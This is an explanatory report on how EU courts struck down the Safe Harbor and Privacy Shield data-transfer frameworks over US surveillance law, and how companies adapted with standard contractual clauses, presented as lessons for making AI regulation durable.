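# What the Collapse of Safe Harbor and Privacy Shield Teaches About Durable AI Regulation

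## What were Safe Harbor and Privacy Shield, and why were they needed?

Safe Harbor and Privacy Shield were arrangements between the European Union and the United States that let companies send Europeans' personal data to the US for commercial purposes. Safe Harbor operated from 2000 to 2015, and Privacy Shield from 2016 to 2020. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, declared both invalid, citing the breadth of US surveillance powers and the lack of legal redress for Europeans. A third arrangement, the Data Privacy Framework (DPF), has been in force since July 2023 and also faces a legal challenge.

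EU law allows personal data to leave the EU only if it remains protected, and the United States has no general privacy law that the EU could accept as equivalent to its own. In *U.S.-EU Privacy Shield and Transatlantic Data Flows*, a report for the US Congress, Archick and Fefer (2021) explain that federal statutes cover particular kinds of data, such as health or financial records, and companies regulate themselves for much of the rest. Yet the two economies trade heavily in services that depend on data. Archick and Fefer report that trade in services that could be delivered over networks exceeded $264 billion in 2020.

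Suppose a German employer hires a US firm to run its payroll. Every month, the employer sends the firm a file with each employee's name, address, bank account, salary and tax details. The file may also show an employee's religion, because German employers withhold church tax. Under EU law, the employer is the controller, because it decides why and how to use the data, and the US firm is the processor, because it only carries out the employer's instructions.

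### The EU rule on transfers

The EU's 1995 Data Protection Directive took effect in 1998, and each member state had to write it into its own law. In principle, the Directive allowed companies to transfer personal data outside the EU only to countries that ensured an "adequate" level of protection. Without such a rule, a company could avoid its duties under EU law by moving a file to a server elsewhere.

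The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) replaced the Directive in May 2018 and binds companies directly. Its rules on transfers fill Chapter V, Articles 44 to 50. A transfer means sending personal data out of the EU, or giving someone outside it access to the data. If a support engineer in Ohio opens the payroll file on a server in Frankfurt, that is a transfer too, even though the file never leaves Germany. (Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway apply the same rules, and data moves freely between them and the EU.)

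The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which has bound all member states since 2009, also treats privacy and data protection as fundamental rights and guarantees a remedy in court. The Charter outranks any decision of the European Commission, the EU's executive, so the Commission can negotiate and approve a transfer arrangement with the United States and still have it struck down in court.

### The legal routes

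Chapter V provides several ways to send data abroad, which exporters consider in a set order. The Irish Data Protection Commission's *Transfers of Personal Data to Third Countries or International Organisations* puts the adequacy decision first. This is a formal finding by the European Commission that a country protects personal data well enough for it to flow there freely. Switzerland and Japan have one. If the payroll firm were in Zurich, the German employer would need no safeguard for the transfer beyond the ordinary contract that any controller signs with a processor.

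When no adequacy decision applies, most companies use standard contractual clauses (SCCs), which are contract terms approved by the Commission. The employer and the US payroll firm sign them, and the firm takes on EU-style duties towards the employees. The parties may add terms but may not contradict the Commission's text. SCCs are cheap to sign and don't need a regulator's approval. Their weakness is that they don't bind the US government, because it isn't a party to the contract.

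The Court of Justice dealt with that weakness in its 2020 ruling on Privacy Shield. According to the European Parliament's *The CJEU judgment in the Schrems II case*, an exporter that uses SCCs must ensure that the data gets protection "essentially equivalent" to that in the EU, with additional measures if necessary, or suspend the transfer. For the payroll file, the employer therefore writes a transfer impact assessment, which checks whether US law and practice would defeat the contract's protections. If they would, the employer adds supplementary measures, such as encryption.

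Binding corporate rules are for company groups. A multinational writes one internal code for personal data, makes it binding on all its subsidiaries and submits it for approval to the data protection authorities, the independent national regulators that enforce EU privacy law. If the German employer belonged to a US group, it could send the payroll file to its parent's personnel department under such rules. They would not cover an outside payroll firm, although that firm could get its own rules approved to cover the client data its group handles.

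At a congressional hearing in November 2015, John Murphy of the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, put the cost of approval at $1 million and the time at 18 months (House Committee on Energy and Commerce, *Examining the EU Safe Harbor Decision and Impacts for Transatlantic Data Flows*, 2016). Murphy was pressing for a new Safe Harbor and had reason to stress the cost of the alternatives. Even at a fraction of that price, this route would make little sense for a small employer with one payroll contract.

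The exceptions in Article 49 come last. They cover, among others, transfers to which the person has explicitly consented and transfers necessary for a contract with that person. For example, a travel agency that books a New York hotel for a customer has to send the hotel the customer's name, and the contract exception covers this. A German lawyer's guide, *Transfers to Third Countries (Data Export)*, notes that the exceptions must be read narrowly and generally justify only occasional transfers.

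The payroll file doesn't fit these exceptions well, because it is sent every month and the employer could pay its staff without sending anything to the United States. Consent is also a weak basis, because an employee can rarely refuse an employer freely and may withdraw consent at any time.

### How Safe Harbor worked

Safe Harbor was an unusual adequacy decision. The European Commission could not find that the United States as a whole protected personal data adequately, so it made the finding only for US companies that promised to follow a set of principles. The US Department of Commerce issued these principles on 21 July 2000. They covered notice, choice, onward transfer to third parties, security, data integrity, access and enforcement. *Commission Decision of 26 July 2000* (2000) recognised them as adequate. The European Parliament had asked for improvements first, but the Commission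 went ahead, reasoning that Parliament had not shown that the Commission would exceed its powers.

A company joined by certifying itself:

- It published a privacy policy that committed it to the principles.
- A corporate officer signed a letter to the Commerce Department that described the company's use of EU data, where the public could read its policy, who would handle complaints and which US agency had jurisdiction over it.
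- The department put the company on a public list, and the benefits ran from the date of the letter.
- The company renewed the letter every year or came off the list.

No European regulator had to inspect the company beforehand. The company could verify its compliance through either an outside review or a self-assessment signed by one of its officers.

US consumer law made the promise enforceable. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. A company that published a privacy promise and broke it had deceived the public, and the FTC could order it to stop. It faced fines only if it then violated the order. The Department of Transportation had the same role for airlines and ticket agents. Banks, most non-profits and telephone carriers could not join, because neither agency had authority over them. Individuals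 could take complaints to a private dispute body or, if the company had agreed, to a panel of European data protection authorities.

Safe Harbor made the transfer simple for the German employer, which looked up the payroll firm on the public list, signed a processing contract and sent the file. The decision expressly covered employee data that an EU company sent to an unaffiliated service provider in the United States. A US company that wanted to receive employee data under Safe Harbor had to cooperate with European authorities, so that an employee in Munich could complain at home. But a US company that received data only to process it did not have to apply the principles to that data, because the employer in Europe stayed responsible. Safe Harbor thus allowed the payroll file to leave the EU, while most of the protection came from the employer's contract.

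The principles also allowed companies to depart from them "to the extent necessary to meet national security, public interest, or law enforcement requirements". If a US agency lawfully demanded the payroll file, the company could hand it over without breaking its promise.

### What Privacy Shield changed

Privacy Shield kept Safe Harbor's system of self-certification. The Commission adopted it in July 2016, nine months after the Court of Justice struck down Safe Harbor, and companies could join from 1 August. A US company still had to certify itself to the Commerce Department every year, publish its commitment and answer to the FTC. The German employer still had to check a list and sign a contract.

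According to Archick and Fefer, Privacy Shield's additions to Safe Harbor dealt mostly with oversight and government access. The new framework added sixteen supplemental principles to the basic seven. It gave individuals free dispute resolution and, as a last resort, binding arbitration. US and EU officials reviewed the programme together each year. The Justice Department and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence wrote letters promising limits on government access to Europeans' data, and the State Department appointed an ombudsman to take complaints about the intelligence agencies.

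The FTC did enforce the frameworks, at least against false claims of membership and similar misstatements, and by June 2020 it had reported actions against dozens of companies. But the US executive branch negotiated both frameworks without a vote in Congress, and neither changed a surveillance statute.

### How many companies relied on them

Archick and Fefer count about 4,500 companies and organisations in Safe Harbor when it was invalidated in October 2015. A month later, members of the House Committee on Energy and Commerce put the figure at just over 4,400 and entered a list of names into the record. Privacy Shield was larger, with 5,380 participants in July 2020 according to Archick and Fefer. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Wilbur Ross Statement on Schrems II Ruling* gives a consistent figure of "5,300+".

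Technology giants were a small minority of these members. More than three-quarters of the firms that relied on Privacy Shield were small or medium-sized. In *Schrems II Put Privacy Shield Program at Risk*, the Future of Privacy Forum, a Washington think tank, counted at least 259 European-headquartered companies in the programme and listed paying employees among their uses of it. Membership figures also understate the number of businesses affected, since one US payroll firm on the list might serve hundreds of European employers that were not.

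### Section 702, Executive Order 12333 and the Snowden disclosures

Two US legal authorities caused most of the trouble that followed. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which Congress passed in 2008, let intelligence agencies compel US communications and cloud providers to hand over the communications of foreigners abroad without individual warrants. A special court approves the general terms of collection once a year, and the agencies then choose their own targets, for example by phone number or email address. US intelligence officials estimate there were 349,823 targets in 2025, as the volunteer news site anoni.net reports in *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026).

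Section 702 lapsed on 12 June 2026, but collection continues because the law allows it until the court's latest yearly approval expires. The Brennan Center for Justice, an advocacy group, calculates that this will happen on 17 March 2027. Congress is debating whether to restore the authority and whether to require a warrant before officials search the collected data for Americans' communications. The warrant requirement would not protect the employee in Munich, because it would cover only searches for Americans' communications.

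Executive Order 12333, which Ronald Reagan signed in 1981, sets out the duties of the US intelligence agencies and is their general authority to gather foreign intelligence, mostly outside the United States. It gives them no power to compel companies, so they use it to collect what they can by their own means, such as tapping cables abroad. No court approves that collection in advance. The agencies could collect the payroll file under the executive order while it crosses the Atlantic, and under Section 702 once it sits with a US provider, such as the cloud company that hosts the payroll firm's systems.

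Few Europeans paid attention to any of this before June 2013, when *The Guardian* and *The Washington Post* began publishing classified documents from Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence service. The documents described PRISM, a programme through which the NSA obtained emails, chats and files from large US internet companies, including Facebook. The German Marshall Fund's *Transatlantic Explainer* calls the disclosures a "mortal blow" to Safe Harbor. They were so damaging because they gave Europeans evidence of how much data the US government might obtain under the national security exception, which had looked like a routine clause. Max Schrems, an Austrian law student, complained to the Irish data protection authority about Facebook's transfers to the United States, and his complaint led to the first of the two rulings.

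Similarly, a court can annul AI rules, a government can revoke or delay them, and a higher level of law can displace them. Companies assume the rules will last when they decide where to keep data, computing and models. Thousands of companies assumed the same about the rules for data transfers, then lost those rules twice in five years. How they and their regulators responded is evidence of how to prepare for similar losses in AI.

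## Why did the court strike down both frameworks?

The Court of Justice objected in both cases to US surveillance law, which let intelligence agencies obtain Europeans' data without the limits and legal remedies that the EU's Charter requires. The court gave its reasons in *Maximillian Schrems v Data Protection Commissioner* (6 October 2015), which lawyers call Schrems I, and *Data Protection Commissioner v Facebook Ireland Ltd, Maximillian Schrems* (16 July 2020), which they call Schrems II.

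### The complaint and the Irish courts

Max Schrems had used Facebook since 2008. Like every user in the EU, he had a contract with Facebook Ireland, which sent some or all of its users' data to servers belonging to its US parent. On 25 June 2013, within weeks of the first Snowden articles, he asked the Irish Data Protection Commissioner to stop those transfers, because US law and practice did not protect his data from surveillance.

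The Irish regulator rejected the complaint as unfounded. There was no evidence that the NSA had looked at Schrems's own data, and the European Commission had already decided in 2000 that Safe Harbor was adequate.

Schrems challenged the refusal in the Irish High Court. That court accepted that US surveillance served necessary aims but found "significant over-reach" by the NSA and other agencies. Europeans had no effective way to be heard because the oversight proceedings were secret and one-sided. Under Irish law alone, the regulator would have had to investigate. But the case depended on EU law, and no national court can declare an EU act invalid. In July 2014 the High Court therefore paused the case and asked the Court of Justice whether the Commission's decision prevented the regulator from investigating.

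The Court of Justice held that a regulator must examine such a complaint with complete independence, even while an adequacy decision is in force. The regulator can't overrule the decision, but if it finds the complaint well founded, it must be able to go to a national court, which can ask the Court of Justice to rule on whether the decision is valid. If the regulator rejects the complaint, the person who made it can also go to a national court. One person's complaint can therefore lead the Court of Justice to invalidate an arrangement that thousands of companies use.

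Schrems had not formally contested the validity of Safe Harbor, and the High Court had not asked about it directly. The Court of Justice ruled on it anyway, because his complaint amounted to a claim that the Commission's finding was wrong.

### The "essentially equivalent" test

The 1995 Directive required "adequate" protection abroad but did not define the word. The Court of Justice held that a foreign country must ensure protection "essentially equivalent" to the EU's, though not identical, through its domestic law or international commitments. The country may use different means, as long as they work in practice. The judges reasoned that under a weaker test, companies could easily get around EU law by processing the data elsewhere.

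The test applies for as long as the adequacy decision does. The Commission must check whether its finding is still justified, both periodically and whenever evidence raises a doubt. A court reviewing the decision must also consider later events. Safe Harbor dated from 2000, but the judges assessed it under a Charter that became binding in 2009 and considered disclosures made in 2013.

The court accepted self-certification in principle, as long as someone detects and punishes violations. But the Safe Harbor principles bound only the companies that joined, not US public authorities. Where US national security requirements conflicted with the principles, companies had to disregard the principles "without limitation". The Commission's decision contained no finding that US law limited government interference with privacy or gave Europeans any legal protection against it. The FTC and the private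 dispute bodies dealt only with commercial conduct. An employee in Munich could complain if a US payroll firm misused her salary details, but she had no recourse if an intelligence agency read them.

The judges then held that, under the Charter, a law that interferes with privacy must contain clear and precise rules and permit only what is strictly necessary. A law fails that test if it authorises the storage of everyone's transferred data without any distinction or objective limit on access. They also held that a law allowing generalised access to the content of communications compromises the "essence" of the right to private life, and that a law giving people no legal means to see, correct or erase their data fails to respect the essence of the right to judicial protection. Because the Charter requires every limitation to respect the essence of a right, a government can't defend either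 kind of law by pointing to the importance of its aims.

The formal ground for the ruling was narrower than this reasoning suggests. The court held that the Commission had never stated that the United States in fact "ensures" adequate protection through its laws or commitments. That omission was enough to invalidate the decision, and the judges did not examine the content of the privacy principles. They also struck down a clause that restricted when national regulators could suspend transfers, because the Commission had no power to impose this limit.

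The Commission could therefore try again with a decision that did contain findings about US surveillance law. Privacy Shield was that attempt.

### How the second case reached Privacy Shield

After the first ruling, the Irish High Court annulled the rejection of Schrems's complaint and the regulator began to investigate. Facebook explained that it made a large part of its transfers under SCCs. Schrems reformulated his complaint in December 2015 and asked the regulator to stop those transfers too.

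In May 2016 the regulator provisionally agreed with him about US law. She also concluded that SCCs could not fix the problem, because they give people rights only against the companies that sign them. She went to the High Court to have the validity of SCCs tested. The High Court heard evidence, with the US government taking part, and sent eleven questions to the Court of Justice in May 2018. Facebook appealed to the Irish Supreme Court against the referral and lost a year later.

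The case did not target Privacy Shield. The regulator had gone to court six weeks before the Commission adopted it, and Facebook did not rely on it for the transfers in dispute. Advocate General Henrik Saugmandsgaard Øe (2019) pointed out in *Opinion of Mr Saugmandsgaard Øe* that Facebook's US parent had joined Privacy Shield only for data about business partners. An Advocate General is a member of the court who gives the judges an independent, non-binding opinion before they decide. He advised them not to rule on Privacy Shield.

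The court still ruled on Privacy Shield because the High Court had asked whether its Ombudsperson gave Europeans a proper remedy. The Commission's finding that US protection was adequate also affected what exporters and the regulator had to do about transfers under SCCs.

### What was wrong with Privacy Shield

This time the Commission had described US surveillance law at length and concluded that surveillance would interfere with people's rights only as far as strictly necessary. The Court of Justice tested that conclusion against the Commission's own description.

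When the special court approved the programmes each year under Section 702, it checked only whether they aimed at foreign intelligence, not whether the agencies had properly targeted individuals. The statute gave foreigners no guarantees and set no limits on the programmes to protect them. But EU law requires any law that permits an interference with rights to define how far that interference may go.

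To fill this gap, the Commission had relied on PPD-28, a binding directive that President Obama had issued to restrain the agencies' overseas surveillance. But the US government conceded, in reply to a question from the judges, that the directive gave individuals no rights they could enforce in court. Executive Order 12333 gave them none either. PPD-28 also allowed the agencies to collect data in bulk when they could not name a specific target. This included data on its way to the United States, and no judge reviewed that access. The court concluded that these programmes went beyond what was strictly necessary.

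The State Department's Ombudsperson was supposed to supply the missing remedy. The court found two faults:

- **Independence.** The Secretary of State appointed the Ombudsperson and received the Ombudsperson's reports. Nothing in the decision protected the official against dismissal.
- **Power.** The US government had promised that the agencies would correct any violation the Ombudsperson found. But the Ombudsperson could not issue orders that bound them, and individuals could not rely on the promise in court.

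The Charter guarantees a hearing before an independent tribunal, and the Ombudsperson fell well short of one. The court declared the whole decision invalid.

Both frameworks relied on companies' promises, which US national security law could override. Privacy Shield added assurances from the executive branch, but these left Section 702 unchanged and gave Europeans no rights they could enforce. Greater diligence by companies would not have helped, since even a payroll firm that kept every promise would have had to obey a lawful demand for its data. Fixing the problem required a change in US law, which neither the companies nor the Commission could make.

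### Why standard contractual clauses survived

The Court of Justice upheld SCCs, although they don't bind the US government, because the Commission approves them without making a finding about any country, which an adequacy decision requires. Companies also use the same clauses for exports to many parts of the world. The Commission therefore did not have to examine each country's law before approving them.

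The clauses needed an effective way to stop a transfer when the recipient could not honour them, and the judges found that they had one. Under the clauses, the US firm declares that it has no reason to believe its national law prevents it from complying. If it can't comply, it must promptly tell the exporter, even when the law forbids it to disclose a particular demand for data. The exporter must then suspend the transfer or end the contract. If the firm reports that a law prevents compliance, data already sent must be returned or destroyed. People harmed by a breach of the clauses can claim compensation.

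This placed a heavy burden on exporters. Before any transfer, the exporter must verify, with the recipient's help where appropriate, whether the destination country's law allows the recipient to keep its promises. The clauses allow for foreign security laws that go no further than necessary in a democratic society. If a law goes further and supplementary measures can't make up for it, the exporter must stop the transfer. If it doesn't, the data protection authority must suspend or prohibit the transfer, unless a valid adequacy decision covers it.

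The German employer therefore had to judge for itself whether Section 702 undermined the protections in its contract, a question on which the Commission had just lost in court. Saugmandsgaard Øe had noted that US surveillance applies whatever legal basis the exporter chooses. After the employer moved the payroll file from Privacy Shield to SCCs, the same agencies could still access it under the same statute.

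*EU-US Data Transfers* (Wahl, 2020) reports that on the day of the ruling, Commission Vice-President Věra Jourová told the press that transatlantic data flows could continue, for instance under standard contractual clauses (SCCs) or binding corporate rules. This was correct in that the clauses remained valid, but the ruling did not guarantee that any particular transfer to the United States would pass the test.

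### Did the court hold the United States to a double standard?

Facebook argued that the EU should not demand from a foreign country what it does not demand from its own members. The EU treaties leave national security to each member state, and the GDPR does not cover the states' own security activities. If a European intelligence agency taps a cable without involving any company, EU data protection law does not apply. Yet the court judged Executive Order 12333, which permits US agencies to do the same, by the EU's Charter.

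Saugmandsgaard Øe took this objection seriously. The transfer rules exist to stop companies from circumventing EU standards, so he thought it would be "wholly unjustified" to expect more of a third country than of a member state. For surveillance that agencies carry out by themselves, he proposed using the European Convention on Human Rights as the standard instead, a separate treaty that binds all the member states, including in security matters.

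The Court of Justice did not adopt his proposal. It held that the treaty's national security reservation applies only to EU member states. A company that sends data to another company for commercial purposes falls under the GDPR, whatever an intelligence agency may later do with the data. The GDPR also expressly requires the Commission to examine a foreign country's national security law. The standard had to be the GDPR read together with the Charter, because the EU has not joined the Convention and the court does not measure EU law against national law.

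In the Court of Justice's *Schrems v Data Protection Commissioner (Opinion)* (2015), Advocate General Yves Bot agreed with the European Parliament that the Charter already bars the EU and its members from legislating for mass, indiscriminate surveillance. A foreign country that permits such surveillance therefore can't count as providing adequate data protection. The court had already applied this standard to EU law in April 2014, when it struck down the EU's directive on the retention of telecommunications data in *Digital Rights Ireland*. In 2016 it applied the Charter to national laws that made telecommunications companies retain data.

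This reply is convincing for surveillance that works through companies, as Section 702 does, but weaker for collection that an agency carries out alone. A member state that taps cables directly is bound by its own constitution and the Convention but not by the Charter, so some of the double standard remains. That doesn't help exporters, because the court's test binds them whether or not European governments would pass it.

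### How foreseeable were the rulings?

The Commission itself had publicly warned about Safe Harbor before the first ruling. In November 2013 it reported that all the companies involved in PRISM appeared to be in Safe Harbor, which had become a "conduit" for US intelligence. It found that Europeans had no redress and that a significant number of members did not fully comply with the principles. It concluded that the current implementation "cannot be maintained". But it feared that revocation would hurt the member companies, so it chose to negotiate improvements with Washington and left the decision in force.

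The court decided *Digital Rights Ireland* in 2014, and three months later the Irish High Court made its findings against the NSA. At the hearing in March 2015, the Commission admitted that Safe Harbor, as then applied, did not guarantee protection of Europeans' data. In his opinion of 23 September, Bot called for the court to declare Safe Harbor invalid and argued that the Commission should have suspended it while negotiating. The judgment came 13 days after the opinion and almost two years after the Commission's own report, so companies that acted on the report had much longer to prepare than those that waited for the opinion.

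Privacy Shield drew criticism before it took effect. Saugmandsgaard Øe lists opinions by the EU's data protection authorities in April 2016 and by the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU's own institutions, in May 2016. The European Parliament expressed concerns in resolutions in April 2017 and July 2018. La Quadrature du Net, a French digital rights group, had a separate action to annul the framework pending from 2016. In October 2017, the Irish High Court found that US law did not give Europeans protection equivalent to the Charter's.

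Costello (2020), in *Schrems II*, calls the second ruling "in many ways, foreseeable" given the EU's earlier case law. Costello wrote with hindsight, but earlier criticism supports this judgment. According to Wahl, the European Data Protection Supervisor noted that the court had confirmed objections that the Supervisor and the EDPB had raised repeatedly.

The legal weakness had been visible for four years by the time the court struck down Privacy Shield, but the timing was much harder to predict. In December 2019 the Advocate General advised the judges to uphold SCCs and leave Privacy Shield for another case, though he added doubts about its validity in case they decided to rule on it. A company that relied on his main advice to predict the ruling would have been right about SCCs and wrong about Privacy Shield.

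### No grace period

EU acts are presumed lawful until the court says otherwise, so companies could rely on each framework until the day of the ruling, but not afterward. In the first judgment, the court did not postpone the effect of its ruling or discuss doing so.

In the second judgment, the Court of Justice refused to keep Privacy Shield in force temporarily. The court can keep an invalid act in force for a time to avoid a legal vacuum, but it held in paragraph 202 that ending Privacy Shield would not create one, because Article 49 of the GDPR sets out when companies may transfer data without an adequacy decision or other safeguards.

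Article 49 prevents a legal vacuum in the sense that some rule governs every transfer, but for the monthly payroll file that rule may be that the transfer has to stop. The court granted no grace period, so any extra time companies got came from regulators who held back from enforcement.

Privacy Shield replaced Safe Harbor about nine months after the first ruling, and the DPF replaced Privacy Shield three years after the second. Companies therefore had no adequacy decision for commercial transfers to the United States for almost half the time between October 2015 and July 2023.

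## What did companies do when the frameworks fell?

Most companies changed their contracts and kept sending data to the US. After each ruling they relied mainly on standard contractual clauses, which many had already signed, and few planned to give up their US suppliers. Most of the evidence comes from surveys by organisations with a stake in the answers, and only a few studies measured what companies actually did.

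### After Safe Harbor

The *IAPP-EY Annual Privacy Governance Report 2016* draws on a 2016 survey of 600 privacy professionals, 63% of whom worked for organisations headquartered in the United States. The IAPP, the professional association for people who manage privacy inside organisations, ran the survey and kept editorial control, and EY, an accounting and consulting firm, sponsored it. The IAPP certifies privacy staff and EY has a privacy practice, so both benefit when compliance looks demanding. We can also learn little from this sample about companies that employ nobody to manage privacy.

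Just over half of the respondents' organisations sent personal data from the EU to the United States. Half of those had belonged to Safe Harbor, but only 34% planned to use Privacy Shield, while 81% used or intended to use standard contractual clauses (SCCs). Pfeifle noted in *Privacy Shield faces skepticism in the marketplace* that the survey ran while officials were still finalising Privacy Shield, which may have lowered the share planning to use it.

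Interest in Privacy Shield grew once it was running. The IAPP's 2017 survey covered 548 organisations. In its early results, 47% of those sending data to the United States planned to use Privacy Shield in the coming year, and 88% planned to use SCCs. If both percentages describe the same group, at least 35% planned to use both. Many companies were willing to join a second self-certification scheme soon after the first one failed, but they also kept their contracts. The share planning to use the Article 49 exceptions rose too, from 27% to 35%, even though regulators read those exceptions narrowly.

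### After Privacy Shield

Some observers expected a sharper break in 2020. *New challenges to transfers of personal data from the EU*, published by the Brussels think tank Bruegel, warned that the ruling might effectively block transfers to the United States "once the dust has settled".

Eight weeks after the ruling, the law firm Fieldfisher published a survey of what organisations intended to do. Fieldfisher's *The results are in* (2020) reports 138 anonymous replies to an online questionnaire that the firm advertised on its blog and LinkedIn. Anyone could answer, so the replies are not representative, and Fieldfisher sells advice on this subject. About three-quarters of respondents said that at least half of their data processors were outside the European Economic Area and the UK. Only 12% intended to reduce their use of such processors, 5% intended to stop using them, and 30% were undecided.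 About 58% said they would ask processors that had relied on Privacy Shield to sign SCCs, and around a third would wait for guidance from regulators.

The *Schrems II Impact Survey Report* (DIGITALEUROPE, BusinessEurope and two other industry associations, 2020) covers a larger survey, with 292 responses collected between 26 October and 18 November. The associations wanted regulators to interpret the ruling leniently, and complained in the foreword that the EDPB's draft guidance would make SCCs very difficult to use. Almost half of the responses came from members of digital trade associations, so technology companies are probably overrepresented.

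The associations estimated that 85% of the companies used SCCs, although only 60% said they did. Another 25% said they did not use SCCs or did not know, but the associations counted them as unaware users because they had an office or used service providers outside the European Economic Area. This inference is rough, because transfers to some countries, such as Switzerland, do not require SCCs, and nobody checked whether the contracts existed. Some of these companies may have been transferring data with no legal basis.

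Four months after the court required companies to reassess their transfers, only 52% of the estimated users of standard contractual clauses (SCCs) had done so. Of those, 92% called the cost moderate or high. The cost figure deserves some caution because it helped the associations' case for lighter rules. The low rate of reassessment is more credible because it reflected badly on their own members.

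The IAPP and FTI Consulting surveyed 473 people that year and found SCC use at 88%, the same as in 2017.

### The new clauses of June 2021

Companies that relied on SCCs soon had to replace them. The versions then in use dated from 2001, 2004 and 2010. They predated the GDPR and did not fit some common arrangements, such as a European processor that passes data to a subcontractor abroad. On 4 June 2021 the Commission adopted a new set. As Fischer (2021) explains in *EU veröffentlicht neue Standard-Datenschutzklauseln*, the new clauses are modular, so the parties choose the text that fits their roles:

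- Module one covers transfers from one controller to another. A German employer would use it to send personnel files to a US parent company that makes its own decisions about staff.
- Module two covers transfers from a controller to a processor, such as the employer's monthly file to the US payroll firm.
- Module three covers transfers between processors, for example when a German payroll firm stores its clients' data with a US cloud company.
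- Module four covers transfers from a processor to a controller, which the old clauses did not address. A German payroll firm would use it to return data to a US client.

The new clauses also turned much of the 2020 ruling into contractual duties. The parties must assess the law and practice of the destination country, record the assessment and show it to a regulator on request. The recipient must tell the exporter about government demands for data where the law allows, and must challenge a demand if it has reasonable grounds to think the demand is unlawful. Regulators reminded companies that signing the clauses did not replace the assessment.

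New contracts had to use the new clauses from 27 September 2021. Older contracts could stay in force until 27 December 2022, as long as the processing did not change. Companies had more than eighteen months to replace their old clauses, whereas the court had given them no time to replace Privacy Shield. They needed the time because a company with 200 foreign suppliers, for example, had to find 200 contracts, work out who was controller and who was processor in each, and get every supplier to sign.

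More than two years after that deadline, SCCs were still the main route. Bitkom's *Datenschutz in der deutschen Wirtschaft* (2026) reports a telephone survey of 603 German companies with at least 20 employees, from July and August 2025, weighted to be representative. Of the 229 companies that sent personal data to the United States, 80% used SCCs, down from 94% in 2023, 21% used the DPF, and 23% named binding corporate rules. The last figure seems high because these rules need regulators' approval, and some respondents may have meant a supplier's rules or an ordinary internal policy.

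In the same survey, five years after the court struck down Privacy Shield, 19% said they were still changing over their transfers or discussing how to deal with the loss of earlier rules. Bitkom, Germany's digital industry association, campaigns for a looser GDPR, so its findings on the burden of compliance suit its position. Respondents had less reason to distort their answers about which legal basis they used.

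### A transfer impact assessment for one vendor

Suppose the German employer assessed its US payroll firm in early 2022, when no adequacy decision covered the United States. The work would run roughly as follows:

1. The employer describes the transfer. Once a month it sends names, bank details, salaries and religious affiliation over an encrypted connection. It asks the payroll firm about subcontractors and learns that a US cloud company hosts the database and that a support team in India can open it. Access from India requires an assessment of Indian law too.
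2. It chooses the legal route. The employer and the payroll firm sign module two, and the payroll firm must bind its subcontractors to the same data protection duties.
3. It examines the law. It checks whether Section 702 covers the payroll firm itself as well as the cloud company. After the 2020 ruling, it can't simply declare US law harmless. It can consult a US government white paper from September 2020 on American safeguards, which Davis Wright Tremaine's *Update on Cross-Border Transfers of Personal Data Following Schrems II* (2020) describes as relevant to SCCs.
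4. It examines practice. The employer asks whether the payroll firm has ever received a demand from an intelligence agency. The 2021 clauses allow the parties to consider such experience if they document it and other evidence supports it. An answer of "never" helps, but it covers only the past, and secrecy orders may prevent the cloud company from answering at all.
5. It looks for supplementary measures. Encryption in transit protects the file from cable taps. Encryption in storage does little against Section 702 if a US company holds the key, because the government can demand the readable data. If only the employer holds the key, the payroll firm can't calculate anyone's pay. The employer could instead replace names with staff numbers and make the bank payments itself, but then it would be doing part of the work it had hired the firm to do.
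6. It decides and records its reasons. The employer can continue, send less data, switch to another provider or stop. It must look at the decision again if the law or the vendor's arrangements change.

The fifth step is the hardest, and Fieldfisher's respondents preferred the measures that disrupted their business least. About 67% expected a processor to encrypt data in transit, and just under 62% wanted contractual or policy commitments limiting government access. Fewer than 28% expected to hold the encryption key themselves. Fieldfisher noted that many services can't run, or can't run easily, if the customer holds the key. Neither encryption in transit nor these commitments would stop a lawful Section 702 demand to the vendor, because the vendor can read the data and the vendor's commitments don't bind the government.

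If an assessment showed a risk of government access, 57% of respondents would add supplementary measures and only 4% would prohibit the transfer. The others were undecided or would transfer the data anyway and document the risk. Just over half planned to carry out assessments, and around 40% said they would do so only for larger or more sensitive transfers. Fieldfisher had some sympathy with them, pointing out that dedicated legal experts need well over a year when the Commission assesses a country.

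### Large and small firms

Small firms were less likely to use SCCs and less likely to know whether they did. The autumn 2020 survey by DIGITALEUROPE and its partners gives the clearest comparison:

| Employees | Estimated to use SCCs | Apparently unaware of using them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 249 | 70% | 39% |
| 250 to 1,999 | 90% | 30% |
| 2,000 or more | 95% | 12% |

Among the smallest firms, more used standard contractual clauses (SCCs) without knowing it than used them knowingly. The firms that were unaware of these clauses could hardly reassess them.

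In the IAPP's 2016 survey of organisations with privacy staff, company size made less difference to the use of SCCs than to whether organisations saw binding corporate rules as an option. Excluding government, finance and health care, 86% of organisations with fewer than 5,000 employees used SCCs or planned to, compared with 78% of those with 75,000 or more. Only 8% of the smaller group saw binding corporate rules as an option, compared with 53% of the largest.

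Smaller firms depended more on the frameworks. In 2017, the IAPP found that 67% of organisations with fewer than 5,000 employees planned to use Privacy Shield, compared with 47% overall. When Privacy Shield fell, each exporter had to assess US law for itself, and that law is no simpler for a small company than for a large one. *The Role and Value of Standard Contractual Clauses in EU-U.S. Digital Trade* (2020), from ITIF, a Washington think tank critical of EU data rules, argued that courts and regulators were making SCCs more expensive and complex.

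Vendors took over some of this work. Fieldfisher advised US vendors to prepare standard answers about data transfers, along with SCCs and a description of their supplementary measures, so they would not have to answer each customer separately. A small customer could sign the package and file it. This saved money, but it left the vendor to judge whether its own country's surveillance law should prevent the sale.

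### What companies did, as measured

Companies' measured behaviour broadly matches their survey answers, but the evidence on the 2020 ruling is thin. After the ruling, noyb, the campaign group founded by Max Schrems, searched major websites in every EU country for Google and Facebook code that sends visitors' data to those companies. It found the code still in use and argued that the sites could have replaced it or switched it off. Because noyb chose the sites by country, type of code and traffic, its search shows that some prominent websites kept the code, but not how common this was.

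At least at universities, the choice of vendor seems to have followed national habits more than transfer law. In *Heads in the Clouds* (2021), Fiebig, Gürses and several co-authors tracked universities' move to public cloud services. Universities in Germany, France, Austria and Switzerland had moved little, while those in the Netherlands, the UK and the United States had often moved core functions, starting long before the pandemic. Germany, France and the Netherlands share the same EU rules on transfers, so those rules can't explain why Dutch universities moved further. The researchers attribute the difference to factors such as the culture of higher education and how each country runs its universities.

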